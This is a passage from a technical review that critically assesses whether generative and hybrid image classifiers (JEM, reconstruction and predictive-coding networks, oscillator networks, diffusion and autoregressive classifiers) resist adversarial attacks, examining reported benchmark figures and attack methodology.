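JEM's result under AutoAttack is the best evidence that hybrid training can make a classifier harder to fool. JEM classifies about two in five attacked images correctly, while the standard network classifies almost none correctly. Most earlier results for generative classifiers did not come from AutoAttack, which masked gradients mislead less easily than plain PGD. JEM's gain in robustness is a little over half that of adversarial training, whose clean accuracy is only about half a percentage point lower than JEM's.

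However, the standard network comes from a separate project, so JEM's other settings may account for part of the 40-point difference. Grathwohl and colleagues' own baseline matches JEM more closely, but they did not test it with AutoAttack.

JEM is much less robust to L∞ attacks. *Your Classifier Can Do More* reports the figures below, apparently using a perturbation budget of 8/255. JEM++ is another later version, designed to train faster and more stably.

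| Classifier | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard supervised | 96.10% | 0.06% | 0% | not given |
| JEM | 92.90% | 7.28% | 4.28% | 38.40 |
| SADA-JEM | 96.03% | 43.64% | 29.63% | 17.38 |
| JEM++ | 93.73% | not given | 41.06% | 37.12 |

The fall in JEM's score from 40.5% to 4.28% is plausible, because the L∞ budget allows changes with an L2 length of up to 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. But SADA-JEM's score falls only slightly, from 31.93% to 29.63%. The two groups may have tested different copies of the model, since its clean accuracy and FID also differ between the tables.

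SADA-JEM also scores 14 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while the gap is at most about 8 points for the adversarially trained networks in the same study. PGD evidently missed many adversarial examples, and an attack stronger than AutoAttack might find more. JEM++'s score would be remarkable if it held up, because Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network scores only 44.04% on RobustBench. *Your Classifier Can Do More* used AutoAttack without adapting it to any of these models, so the two high scores need to be checked with adaptive attacks before anyone relies on them.

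### Better images, less robustness

SADA-JEM generates much better images than JEM but is 8.6 points less robust under the L2 attack, the opposite of what should happen if a better model of images made a classifier more robust. The L∞ results don't show a consistent pattern either. SADA-JEM is more robust than JEM, but JEM++ is more robust than SADA-JEM despite generating worse images.

The adversarially trained network is an even clearer counterexample. Its loss has no image term, yet it has a better FID than JEM and nearly twice JEM's robust accuracy. Robustness may therefore help a network generate images, as well as the reverse. Generating an image from a classifier means following its pixel gradients, which works better if those gradients point towards recognisable features.

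FID imperfectly measures what a model has learned about p(x). It scores a sample of generated images and reveals little about the energy close to a particular photograph, where an attack takes place. A model could generate excellent images of cats and still have a steep drop in energy close to a real cat photograph. This could also reconcile the results, since the image term might help by changing the slopes around real images, while sample quality depends on other parts of the energy surface.

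*Your Classifier Can Do More* proposes a similar explanation. It compares the energy of each clean image with that of its attacked version and finds an average gap of 10.18 for the standard network, 5.93 for JEM, 2.66 for SADA-JEM and 1.46 for an adversarially trained network. Robustness under PGD rises as the gap shrinks. The paper concludes that JEMs gain their robustness by narrowing this gap, even though they never train on attacked images.

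The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper's plots use the joint energy E(x, y), which is the negative of the logit for label y. If the gaps use the same energy with the correct label, a small gap means that the attack barely lowered the correct label's logit, which is nearly what it means for a classifier to be robust. The gap would then measure robustness without explaining its cause.

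### Is it just smoothness?

A classifier can resist small changes to an image because its outputs change slowly, even if it doesn't model images. Suppose the correct logit leads the runner-up by 2, and that lead can shrink by at most 4 per unit of L2 change to the input. No attack with an L2 length below 0.5 can then change the label. Halving the maximum rate while keeping the same lead would double this safe distance to 1.

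Smoothness plausibly explains part of JEM's gain in robustness. Langevin sampling follows the slope of the energy in steps of fixed size, so it works badly when the slope changes abruptly. Training with such a sampler may therefore favour smoother networks. In that case the image term would be responsible for the robustness, but a direct penalty on steep slopes might have the same effect with much less computation and no risk of collapse.

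Some networks become more robust through smoothing alone, without a generative objective. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) reports that smoothing a network's random filters made it significantly more robust to adversarial changes. The tests used FGSM and PGD, which are weak attacks.

An image term does not guarantee smoothness. Yin and colleagues note that an earlier energy-based method needed an explicit gradient penalty to remain stable, and Du and Mordatch needed spectral normalisation for a similar reason. Smoothness may therefore come partly from the measures researchers add to make the image term trainable.

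The image term also affects only indirectly the slope an attacker uses, which is that of the difference between two logits. When a network is confident, the largest logit accounts for almost all of the sum in E(x), so the energy is close to minus that logit. The image term can therefore keep the cat logit steady around a cat photograph while still allowing the dog logit to rise steeply, at least until it approaches the cat logit.

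Training noise is another possible explanation. Grathwohl and colleagues added random noise to the training images, with a standard deviation of 0.03 on a −1-to-1 scale, or 0.015 on a 0-to-1 scale. Across an image's 3,072 values, the 0.015 noise has a typical L2 length of 0.83, which is larger than the perturbation budget of 0.5 in the AutoAttack comparison.

The effects of this noise on a classifier's score mostly cancel, because the changes are random. In a linear classifier, an attack with an L2 length of 0.5 shifts the score about 33 times as much as the noise typically does. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that training on noise gave little protection against FGSM. The noise is therefore unlikely to account for the whole 40-point gain, although it could contribute. Grathwohl and colleagues describe it as part of the preprocessing for all their models, but do not specify whether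 those models include the supervised baseline.

A proper control would be a second network trained with the same architecture, noise and optimiser but without the image-modelling term, with AutoAttack run on both networks. A third network, trained with a gradient penalty in place of that term, would show whether smoothness alone produces the same gain.

### Changing only the objective

Chang Ortega and colleagues have already built most of this experiment, for a different purpose. They trained 11 JEMs with the same architecture and data, changing only the weight α between the two objectives:

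α · r · log p(x) + (1 − α) · log p(y | x)

At α = 0 the network is a standard discriminative classifier, and at α = 1 it is trained only to model images. The factor r, the ratio between the lengths of the two terms' gradients with respect to the weights, rescales the image term so that both gradients have equal length at α = 0.5. Without r, one gradient could be orders of magnitude larger than the other, and α would not reflect the terms' relative influence on training.

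They compared the networks with people on six benchmarks:

- which of two distorted image patches looks more like the original
- how glossy a surface looks
- how people's answers divide on ambiguous CIFAR-10 images
- which mistakes people make on transformed photographs
- whether shape or texture decides the label when the two conflict
- which parts of a photograph people find useful for recognising an object.

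On every benchmark, the most human-like network had an intermediate value of α, often around 0.5. Because so little else varied, this is good evidence that the mixture of objectives affects what a network learns. Other comparisons provide weaker evidence. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wolff and colleagues in which blurring a discriminative model's inputs reproduced part of generative models' apparent advantage in using shape.

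None of the six benchmarks is an adversarial attack, and the appendices cited in the main text cover related work, training and these same benchmarks. The closest to one is the test on transformed photographs, which measures robustness to distribution shift. The experimenters choose the transformations in advance and apply them to every network, whereas an attacker tailors the change to the network. A network can therefore perform well on the transformed photographs and still fail completely under attack. The study's main score on this benchmark is also a measure of whether a network makes the same mistakes as people, rather than of its accuracy.

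A natural next step would be to run AutoAttack on the study's CIFAR-10 networks at several perturbation budgets. If robust accuracy rose steadily as α increased from zero, the image term would be the most likely cause. Measuring the same networks' logit slopes would show how much of the gain smoothness could explain.

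## Do networks that reconstruct their input resist attack?

Training a JEM is slow and unstable because the network has to generate images by sampling as it learns. A hybrid can avoid this by learning to reconstruct its input, which needs no sampling.

### Reconstruction error as an image term

Such a network has an encoder that turns the image into features, a classifier that reads a label from those features, and a decoder that redraws the image from them. If x̂ is the redrawn image, the training loss is

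loss = −log p(y | x) + λ · ‖x − x̂‖²

*A Robust Classification-autoencoder to Defend Outliers and Adversaries* (2021) uses a loss of this form. The effect of the weight λ depends on whether the error is a sum or an average. If every value of a CIFAR-10 image is off by 0.1, the squared error is 30.7 as a sum and 0.01 as an average. With λ = 0.1, the image term adds 3.07 to the loss if the error is summed and 0.001 if it is averaged. The cross-entropy of the cat photograph was 0.13, so the image term would dominate training with the sum and hardly matter with the average.

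Reconstruction error is also a weaker measure than log p(x). A decoder that copied every input perfectly would have zero error on static as well as on photographs, so a low error doesn't show that an image is natural.

Some researchers use the decoder only during training and then remove it, which leaves an ordinary classifier open to the usual attacks. Others keep the decoder and let its output change the classifier's answer. An attacker then has to compute gradients through the decoder too, sometimes many times, and most published tests don't do this adequately.

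### An autoencoder in front of the classifier

The simplest feedback system is an autoencoder, an encoder and decoder trained to copy images, placed in front of a classifier. *A Generative Model Based Adversarial Security of Deep Learning and Linear Classifier* (Catak, Sivaslioglu and Sahinbas, 2020) trains one on MNIST and passes its reconstructions to the classifier in place of the original digits. This defense should work if the autoencoder has learned to draw only digits and so leaves out the attacker's changes.

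A two-pixel example shows why the attacker's knowledge matters. Suppose the two pixels are always equal in natural images, and the autoencoder has learned to replace both with their average. The classifier computes the score 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.45 and gives the correct label when the score is positive. The attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1.

| | Image | Reconstruction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
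| No attack | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.05 |
| Attack on the classifier alone | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.05 |
| Attack on the whole system | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | −0.05 |

Without the autoencoder, the first attack would lower the score to −0.45. The autoencoder removes this attack's perturbation completely, so the classifier appears perfectly robust when tested with this attack alone. But the autoencoder and the classifier together form one longer network, and backpropagation gives the gradient of the whole network. The second attack uses that gradient and succeeds. The autoencoder did make the classifier harder to fool, since the worst attack now lowers the score by 0.1 instead of 0.5, but measuring this improvement requires the second attack.

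Accurate reconstruction also doesn't guarantee a correct label. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation* (2025) proves this by constructing a case in which an autoencoder reconstructs clean inputs perfectly and attacked inputs almost perfectly, but the classifier is still easy to fool because it is sensitive to the tiny remaining error.

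In *DAFAR*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2021) trained a decoder jointly with the classifier, using the same features for both. The system rejects an image if its reconstruction error looks abnormal and otherwise classifies the reconstruction. On MNIST, they found that FGSM at 0.3 shifted the features almost three times as far as random noise of similar strength, which would explain why attacked images reconstruct badly. The system detected every FGSM image on MNIST, and its accuracy on an equal mix of clean and PGD-attacked CIFAR-10 images was close to 100%. The classifier's clean accuracy was 99.24% on MNIST and 86.17% on CIFAR-10.

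These results mainly concern an attacker who knows the classifier but not the defence. Liu and colleagues chose this attacker because companies usually keep their defences secret. An attacker who knew the defence would look for an image that gets the wrong label and reconstructs well, and the decoder supplies the gradients needed for both.

Accuracy can fall sharply when an attack targets the whole system. *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervision* (2021) introduced SOAP, which adjusts each test image by gradient descent to lower a self-supervised loss, which needs no label. The paper concludes that attackers gain nothing from knowing about this loss. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), Croce, Gowal and colleagues tested the version that had done best on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 83.7%. The original evaluation had found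 51.02% accuracy on FGSM images made for the classifier without the adjustment. Croce, Gowal and colleagues used a 1,000-iteration attack that pushed every intermediate image towards a wrong label, and accuracy fell to 3.7%.

### CNN-F: a network that redraws its own features

Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, built the decoder into the classifier. Their network, CNN-F, is a convolutional network that revises its answer in a loop:

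1. The first layers turn the image into features h, and the remaining layers compute the logits.
2. A feedback pathway runs the network backwards from the logits to generate the features g that would fit this answer.
3. The features move part of the way towards the generated ones, h ← h + η(g − h). With η = 0.1, a feature of 2.0 whose generated value is 1.0 becomes 1.9.
4. The remaining layers compute new logits from the updated features, and the loop repeats.

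After the first pass, the feedback also affects the activation functions. A unit with a negative feedback value flips the sign of its input before applying the ReLU. The loop is meant to settle on a label and a set of features that agree with each other.

The training loss combines cross-entropy with the reconstruction error at every iteration, in the ratio 1 to 0.1. The feedback pathway uses the same weights as the forward one, so the reconstruction error also trains the classifier.

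A small CNN-F trained on unaltered images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, was more accurate than an ordinary convolutional network under both FGSM and 40-step PGD. Its advantage was larger at larger ε. Training with more iterations of the feedback loop raised accuracy under PGD. A network trained with five iterations also corrected some of its wrong answers as the loop ran at test time.

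However, the attacks in these tests targeted the logits from the first pass, before any feedback. Huang's group also tried attacking the final answer, but this worked less well, so they reported the first-pass attack. The reasons they give describe masked gradients. The unusual activation functions have no exact derivative, so the attack had to approximate it, and the unrolled loop is several times deeper than the plain network. Attacking the first pass also makes the effect of the iterations hard to interpret, because the attack should lose some of its force as the loop moves the features away from those the attacker targeted.

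Their results for adversarially trained networks are better evidence, because they include SPSA, an attack that needs no backpropagation. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Clean accuracy was 79.09% for the ordinary network and 78.68% for CNN-F.

| Attack | Ordinary network | CNN-F, attack on first pass | CNN-F, attack on final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 42.31% | 48.90% | 49.35% |
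| SPSA | 66.61% | 68.75% | 51.46% |

PGD beats SPSA by 24 points on the ordinary network but by only two on CNN-F's final answer. Targeting the final answer made SPSA 17 points more effective but did not improve PGD. The final answer is therefore the right target, and PGD probably gained nothing from it because its gradients were poor. A better attack through the loop might well remove CNN-F's lead of about seven points.

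### Predictive coding

CNN-F borrows from predictive coding, a theory of the brain in which each layer predicts the activity of the layer below it and uses the errors to correct itself. Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, added this process to two image networks already trained on ImageNet. With their default settings, each step updates a layer as follows:

new activity = 0.8 × (signal from the layer below) + 0.1 × (prediction from the layer above) + 0.1 × (old activity) − 0.01 × (gradient of the error in predicting the layer below)

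They trained only the feedback connections, using reconstruction error, and left the classifier's weights unchanged. The network at step 0 is therefore the original classifier, which makes it an unusually good baseline.

Choksi and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images that the network classified correctly at every step, aiming for a chosen wrong label. On average, the attacks succeeded less often at later steps, with some reversals. The researchers say that the networks remain far from the best defences. Their measure is also lenient, because it doesn't count an attack as successful if the network gives a wrong label other than the chosen one. They also tried an attack that uses only the network's decisions, and so avoids bad gradients, but they tested it on just 100 images and one of the two networks.

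*Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding* (Ganjidoost and Orchard, 2024) uses a separate predictive coding network to restore attacked images before classification. The network first holds the attacked image fixed while its internal activity settles, then lets the pixels change too, and they drift towards an image that the network predicts better. The table shows how often a small convolutional classifier was wrong on attacked images before and after restoration. On clean images, the classifier's accuracy was 96.50% for MNIST and 72.52% for CIFAR-10.

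| Images | Attack | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 73.95% | 11.60% |
| MNIST | Average of FGSM, PGD and a similar iterative attack | 22.41% | 16.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 99.96% | 17.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | Average of FGSM, PGD and a similar iterative attack | 76.13% | 53.23% |

The large improvements are all against Carlini–Wagner. That attack keeps its changes small, so its images probably lie just across the decision boundary, where almost any alteration might bring them back. Ganjidoost and Orchard describe the method as ineffective against the other three attacks. They list ε as 0.75 for those attacks. If the attacks worked properly, that value can't be on the 0-to-1 scale, because a change of 0.5 is enough to turn every digit grey.

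The table also covers only images that the predictive coding network classified correctly before the attack, which were 74% of MNIST but only 23% of CIFAR-10. On the MNIST digits it misclassified, restoration did not reduce the error from the three attacks (37.12% before restoration and 37.24% after).

Every attack used only the classifier's gradients, so none of them tested the combined system. An attacker could unroll the settling process, or approximate its backward pass as Athalye and colleagues did for PixelDefend.

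### Oscillators that learn by prediction

Habibi and colleagues achieved the strongest result in this family, 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, using oscillatory predictive learning. Training took about 1/358 as much computation as training a leading adversarially trained model.

The first of the method's two parts is a type of network introduced by Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024) in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*. Its units are oscillators, each a point on a circle or sphere. At every step, an oscillator rotates at its own learned rate while the image and the neighbouring oscillators pull it towards a common direction. A small change to one part of the image might have little effect, because the neighbours pull the affected oscillators back.

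The second part is a pretraining task without labels. The network receives altered copies of an image and learns to predict its features for one copy from its features for another. This isn't strictly reconstruction, because the network predicts features rather than pixels. The researchers then discard the prediction layers and train the network to classify.

They tested each part separately at 8/255. For the white-box attack, they used the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, because the oscillators start in random positions. For the transfer attack, they used images made with 100 steps of PGD against a ResNet-50, a standard image network.

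| Network | Predictive pretraining | Clean accuracy | White-box attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 82.17% | 0.31% | not given |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 82.04% | 0.17% | not given |
| Oscillatory | No | 84.99% | 64.98% | 67.05% |
| Oscillatory | Yes | 86.81% | 76.63% | 70.59% |

This attack was far more thorough than those on the earlier feedback networks. Because the network runs only nine oscillator steps, the attacker could differentiate through all of them, averaging over 20 random starts. Lengthening a separate PGD attack from 50 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, so that attack had nearly converged by step 50.

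But adversarial images made for a different network fooled the full method more often than the white-box attack did, which is a warning sign of masked gradients. The white-box attack must therefore have missed adversarial examples for at least about 6% of the images. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the score further.

The transfer results also weaken the case for prediction. Pretraining appears to add almost 12 points under the white-box attack but only 3.5 under the transfer attack, and about half of that smaller gain matches the rise in clean accuracy. Pretraining may have made the gradients less useful to an attacker as well as making the network more robust.

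Most of the apparent robustness comes from the oscillators. Miyato's group trained an oscillator network only to classify unaltered images, and measured 88.91% accuracy on clean images and 58.91% under AutoAttack, compared with 0% under attack for a ResNet-18. The effect is fragile. When Habibi's group replaced oscillators on a circle with oscillators on a sphere in four dimensions, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% but robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. In their appendix, two runs with identical listed settings have robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%. Nobody has explained why such similar networks differ so much.

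A version with fixed starting positions scored 76.81%. It would be much easier to test, because evaluators could run the standard AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack and needs no averaging, and then run an attack that starts from the successful transferred images.

### Does the decoder help if it is only there for training?

The ResNet-50 rows are the clearest evidence on using such a task only in training, since the architecture and the attack stay the same. Predictive pretraining gave no robustness. But the long training on labels that followed might have erased any benefit, and reconstructing pixels might work differently from predicting features.

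Learning to reconstruct the input could help a network resist attack. Take the earlier example with the sturdy feature A (±1) and the fragile feature B (±0.05). If the encoder has room for only one of them, it keeps A, because losing A adds 1 to the squared error and losing B adds only 0.0025. If it has room for both, keeping B reduces the error further, and the classifier can then rely on B. Many encoders keep a lot of detail because they have to redraw the image well.

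An early experiment fits this more pessimistic view. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) describes an MNIST classifier with a decoder that redraws the digit from the logits. An iterative attack could still fool the classifier. The decoder helped only to detect attacks, because the digits it redrew from attacked images looked wrong. Reconstruction error was higher for an attacked digit than for a clean one 96.2% of the time, but the attack was not designed to keep that error low.

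## Are classifiers built on diffusion and autoregressive models robust?

Diffusion models learn to recover an image from a noisy version of it, which is harder than copying an image, as reconstruction networks learn to do. Researchers have mainly used diffusion models against adversarial examples either as the classifier itself or to clean an image before an ordinary network classifies it.

### Classifying by removing noise

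A diffusion model trains on photographs mixed with random noise. At noise level t, the mixture is

xₜ = √αₜ · x + σₜ · e

where e is an image of pure Gaussian noise. At higher levels, the noise drowns out more of the photograph. The network sees xₜ and predicts e. A class-conditional model also receives a label, such as "cat".

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, turned such a model into a classifier:

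1. Add noise to the image at many levels.
2. At each level, predict the noise once for every possible label.
3. Average the squared prediction errors for each label.
4. Pick the label with the lowest average.

The method works because the right label helps the network guess what lies under the noise. Suppose the weighted errors for a cat photograph are as follows:

| Label given to the network | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise | Average |
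|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10 | 14 | 30 | 18 |
| Dog | 11 | 18 | 31 | 20 |

The errors also give class probabilities, because they set a lower bound on the likelihood:

log p(x | y) ≥ C − average of [wₜ · ‖predicted noise − e‖²]

The average runs over noise levels and noise images, wₜ is a weight for each level, and C is a small constant. Chen and colleagues substitute this bound for log p(x | y) in Bayes' rule. With equal priors, the difference of 2 in the table gives "cat" a probability of 88%. This probability is exact only if the gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood is the same for every label.

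The method is slow because it runs the network once for each class at each noise level, so ten classes and 1,000 noise levels require 10,000 runs for one image. Chen and colleagues cut this to one run per noise level by training a network that predicts the noise for all ten labels at once. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* measured about 415,000 billion operations per image for a diffusion classifier with 90.3% accuracy. A ResNet-50 needed 4.1 billion operations and reached 91.9%.

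### How robust are diffusion classifiers?

Chen and colleagues attacked 512 CIFAR-10 test images. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, with gradients adapted to the defence where necessary. None of the generative classifiers used adversarial training.

| Classifier | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based generative classifier | 95.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| JEM | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% |
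| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% |
| Cleaning step, then an ordinary network | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% |
| Cleaning step, then the diffusion classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% |
| Adversarially trained (L∞) | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% |
| Adversarially trained (L2) | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% |

JEM's score of 26.37% is well below the 40.5% that Yin and colleagues reported for the same attack and L2 budget. Sampling error on 512 images is only about ±4 points, so the two groups probably tested different copies of the model or ran the attack differently. The 40.5% figure may overstate JEM's gain over a standard network.

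The plain diffusion classifier did much better than JEM. This result is fairly easy to trust because AutoAttack can run on the classifier directly and the gradients barely change between noise draws (their cosine similarity is about 98%). At the L2 budget, the classifier beat the network trained against L∞ attacks and came within eight points of the one trained against L2 attacks, but it fell far behind both at the larger L∞ budget.

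Chen and colleagues blame the weaker L∞ result on imperfect density estimation, because an ideal diffusion classifier kept 100% accuracy under the same attacks. But their ideal model minimises its loss on both the training and test images, so it has in effect memorised them. It labels an input by its distance from stored examples of each class, and an attacked test image is still very close to the original. Its 100% accuracy therefore doesn't show that a better model would be robust on images it had never seen.

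### The cleaning step

To improve the L∞ result, Chen and colleagues adjust each image before classifying it. They take five gradient steps to lower the noise-prediction error, without using a label, and change each pixel value by at most 8/255. They call the full system the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC).

Most of RDC's L∞ robustness seems to come from its cleaning step. An ordinary network with the same step scored 71.68%, so using a diffusion model to choose the label added only four points. RDC also beat the best adversarially trained network by only about 24 images.

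The score depends on how well the attack handled the five cleaning steps. Exact gradients needed too much memory, so the main attack's backward pass treated each step as if it left the image unchanged. The researchers could check this approximation only on a version with one cleaning step, where exact gradients gave 69.53% and the approximation gave 69.92%. The approximation may be worse over five steps.

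Each cleaning step in RDC uses one randomly chosen noise level, and Chen and colleagues found that this made the system much more robust than using all levels. They think the randomness helps the optimiser escape poor solutions, but it could also make the system look more robust than it is, by making it harder for an attack to find images that fool it. SOAP also adjusts each test image by gradient descent, and it looked robust until Croce, Gowal and colleagues attacked every intermediate image, so RDC needs a similar test.

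RDC also kept 89.45% accuracy under StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels instead of changing their values, while the adversarially trained networks fell to about 5% or less. A defence that never trains on attacks might well generalise better to new ones. But StAdv caused no extra errors in the plain diffusion classifier, so it would be worth checking whether the attack works at a larger budget.

*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports 79.52% accuracy for diffusion classifiers under AutoAttack, but its test is much weaker. The adversarial images were generated against a ResNet-50, so the score measures only how well they transfer to diffusion classifiers.

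### Proofs of robustness

*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses the doubt about attacks by proving that small changes cannot alter the label. It first shows that a diffusion classifier's probabilities can change only at a limited rate, whatever the size of the image. The rate is limited because the classifier averages over Gaussian noise, and two nearly identical images look almost the same once both are noisy.

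That limit guarantees little on its own. The average safe L2 distance was 0.156, and the proof cannot give more than 0.39. To improve on it, the researchers used randomised smoothing. This method adds noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and takes a vote. If p₁ is a lower bound on the winner's share of the votes and p₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's, the label is safe within the L2 distance

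R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 90% and p₂ = 10%, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

Smoothing works with any classifier, but it is only useful if the classifier can recognise noisy images. The researchers therefore derived a likelihood bound for images that are already noisy, so that an existing diffusion model could classify them without further training. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, they certified these shares:

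| Method | L2, 0.25 | L2, 0.5 | L2, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with an ordinary network | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% |
| Diffusion denoising, then an ordinary network | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% |
| Noisy-image diffusion classifier | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% |

This is the best evidence that a generative classifier can be robust without adversarial training. No attack within an L2 distance of 0.5 can push this classifier's accuracy on those images below 70.7%, apart from a small statistical error in counting votes. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, its certified accuracy at the same distance was 38.3%, and its clean accuracy was 54.4%.

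The guarantee does not extend to the usual L∞ test. If every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image can change by the same amount, an L2 distance of 0.5 covers changes of only about 2.3/255. Computing the guarantee with 10,000 votes, 1,000 noise levels and ten classes also takes 100 million network runs per image by the paper's formula, or a billion according to its text.

### Is it the likelihood or the noise?

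The score-based generative classifier is some evidence that modelling images does not by itself make a classifier robust. Like the diffusion classifier, it compares p(x | y) across labels, but it calculates the likelihood by integration instead of averaging noise-prediction errors. It was slightly more accurate than the diffusion classifier on clean images, but its robust accuracy was zero.

This suggests that averaging over noise matters more than having a likelihood. Chen and colleagues also found that using far fewer noise levels hardly changed the diffusion classifier's clean accuracy but made it much less robust. They argue that with fewer levels the errors track the likelihood less closely, but less averaging could also explain the result. The two classifiers differ in other ways too, so a proper test would use one trained model and vary only how it computes the score.

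The certified results support the same conclusion. Smoothing gives an ordinary network some protection, and a diffusion model increases it mainly because it handles noisy images well. The noisy-image diffusion classifier beat diffusion denoising followed by an ordinary network by four to six points, but it removes both the separate denoising step and the ordinary network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either change. When Chen and colleagues kept a denoising step and used a diffusion classifier only to label the result, they certified 68.8% of images at a distance of 0.25 and 41.2% at 0.75. Both figures are lower than those for denoising followed by an ordinary network, although that method had extra training data. Comparing likelihoods therefore brought no clear gain unless the classifier could also process the noisy image directly.

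### Autoregressive classifiers

An autoregressive model predicts an image piece by piece, each piece from the ones before it. The pieces are tokens, entries from a fixed list of small visual patterns. A visual autoregressive (VAR) model arranges them in maps r₁, r₂, …, from a coarse sketch of the image to fine detail, so that

log p(x | y) = log p(r₁ | y) + log p(r₂ | r₁, y) + …

All the tokens of a test image are known, so one run of the network gives the image's likelihood under one label. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* saves more time by using the coarse maps to rule out most labels. The final version was 89.3% accurate on the 100-class subset, within one percentage point of the diffusion classifier, and used 1/89 of the computation.

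The tests cover unusual photographs and drawings, but not gradient-based attacks. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that are hard for networks to classify, the VAR classifier scored 10.0%, a ResNet-50 scored 2.0%, and a vision transformer scored 21.7%. On the other collections, the VAR classifier had no clear advantage over discriminative networks. The diffusion classifier did unusually well on sketches, which the paper attributes to training on noisy images, not to the generative objective.

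One reason to expect VAR classifiers to be vulnerable is that adding a little noise to the model's internal features changed 69% of the tokens, although the image rebuilt from them looked almost the same. Averaging the likelihood over several noisy versions of the features raised clean accuracy from 83.3% to 88.3%. An attacker could look for the token changes that most favour a wrong label. Converting features to tokens involves rounding, so a gradient attack would need an approximate backward pass, like the one Athalye and colleagues used against thermometer encoding. Without one, the attack could fail for lack of useful gradients, and a VAR classifier could look robust even if it is not.

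A model that generates better images can also classify them less accurately. As the VAR model grew, its FID improved from 12.00 to 5.26, but the basic classifier's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 65.0%. Larger models predicted fine detail well even when given the wrong label, so the label made less difference to the likelihood. Fetaya and colleagues had predicted this problem, reasoning that a label contributes only a few bits of information.

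### One network for generating and classifying

Some hybrids use a diffusion objective to train a network that also predicts labels directly. EGC is an energy-based version that learns both p(y | x) and the slope of log p(x). Yin and colleagues compared it with adversarially trained networks on ImageNet, using AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 3:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
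|---|---|---|---|
| EGC | 78.90% | 13.56% | 6.05 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 |
| Adversarially trained WRN-50-4 | 71.25% | 45.86% | 37.33 |

Spread evenly over a 256 × 256 image, this budget allows each value to change by only about 1.7/255. EGC generates better images and classifies clean images more accurately than either of the other networks, but it has about a third of the ResNet-50's robust accuracy, despite having 20 times as many parameters. The comparison doesn't include a network of EGC's design with standard supervised training, so it's unclear how much of the 13.56% comes from the diffusion objective.

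HybViT, a similar hybrid, did worse on CIFAR-10. It learns log p(x) with a diffusion objective and log p(y | x) with ordinary cross-entropy. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it was 95.90% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate under both the L∞ and L2 attacks. As in JEM, the log p(x) term can help only through the shared weights, and in HybViT it gave no measurable protection at these budgets.

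### Frozen diffusion features

A less compute-intensive approach keeps a trained diffusion model fixed and adds a small classifier, called a head, that takes the model's internal features as input. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, 2025) added noise to each CIFAR-10 image and ran it through a diffusion model trained without labels. They then trained either a linear head or an attention head on the resulting features, without adversarial training. BIM in the table is a version of FGSM that takes many small steps.

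| Classifier | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD, 20 steps | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 73.00% | 47.98% | 36.94% | 39.43% | 44.38% | 56.00% |
| Linear head | 81.00% | 72.38% | 63.14% | 60.64% | 59.55% | 4.00% |
| Standard vision transformer | 97.88% | 44.01% | 0.76% | 0.27% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The attention head's 56% accuracy under AutoAttack cannot be a sound measurement of robustness. AutoAttack includes APGD, so under the same conditions, accuracy can't be higher under AutoAttack than under APGD. Here it is almost 12 points higher, and even FGSM lowers accuracy more than AutoAttack does. If the attacks used the same budget, the lowest accuracy in the row, 36.94%, is a better upper bound on robust accuracy.

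The noise that the classifier adds to every image may explain the contradiction. Yagoda and colleagues do not report averaging the attack over draws of this noise, and they do not give the ε used for these scores. The AutoAttack results are all whole percentages, which would fit a test on only 100 images, where the 95% margin of error would be about ±10 points.

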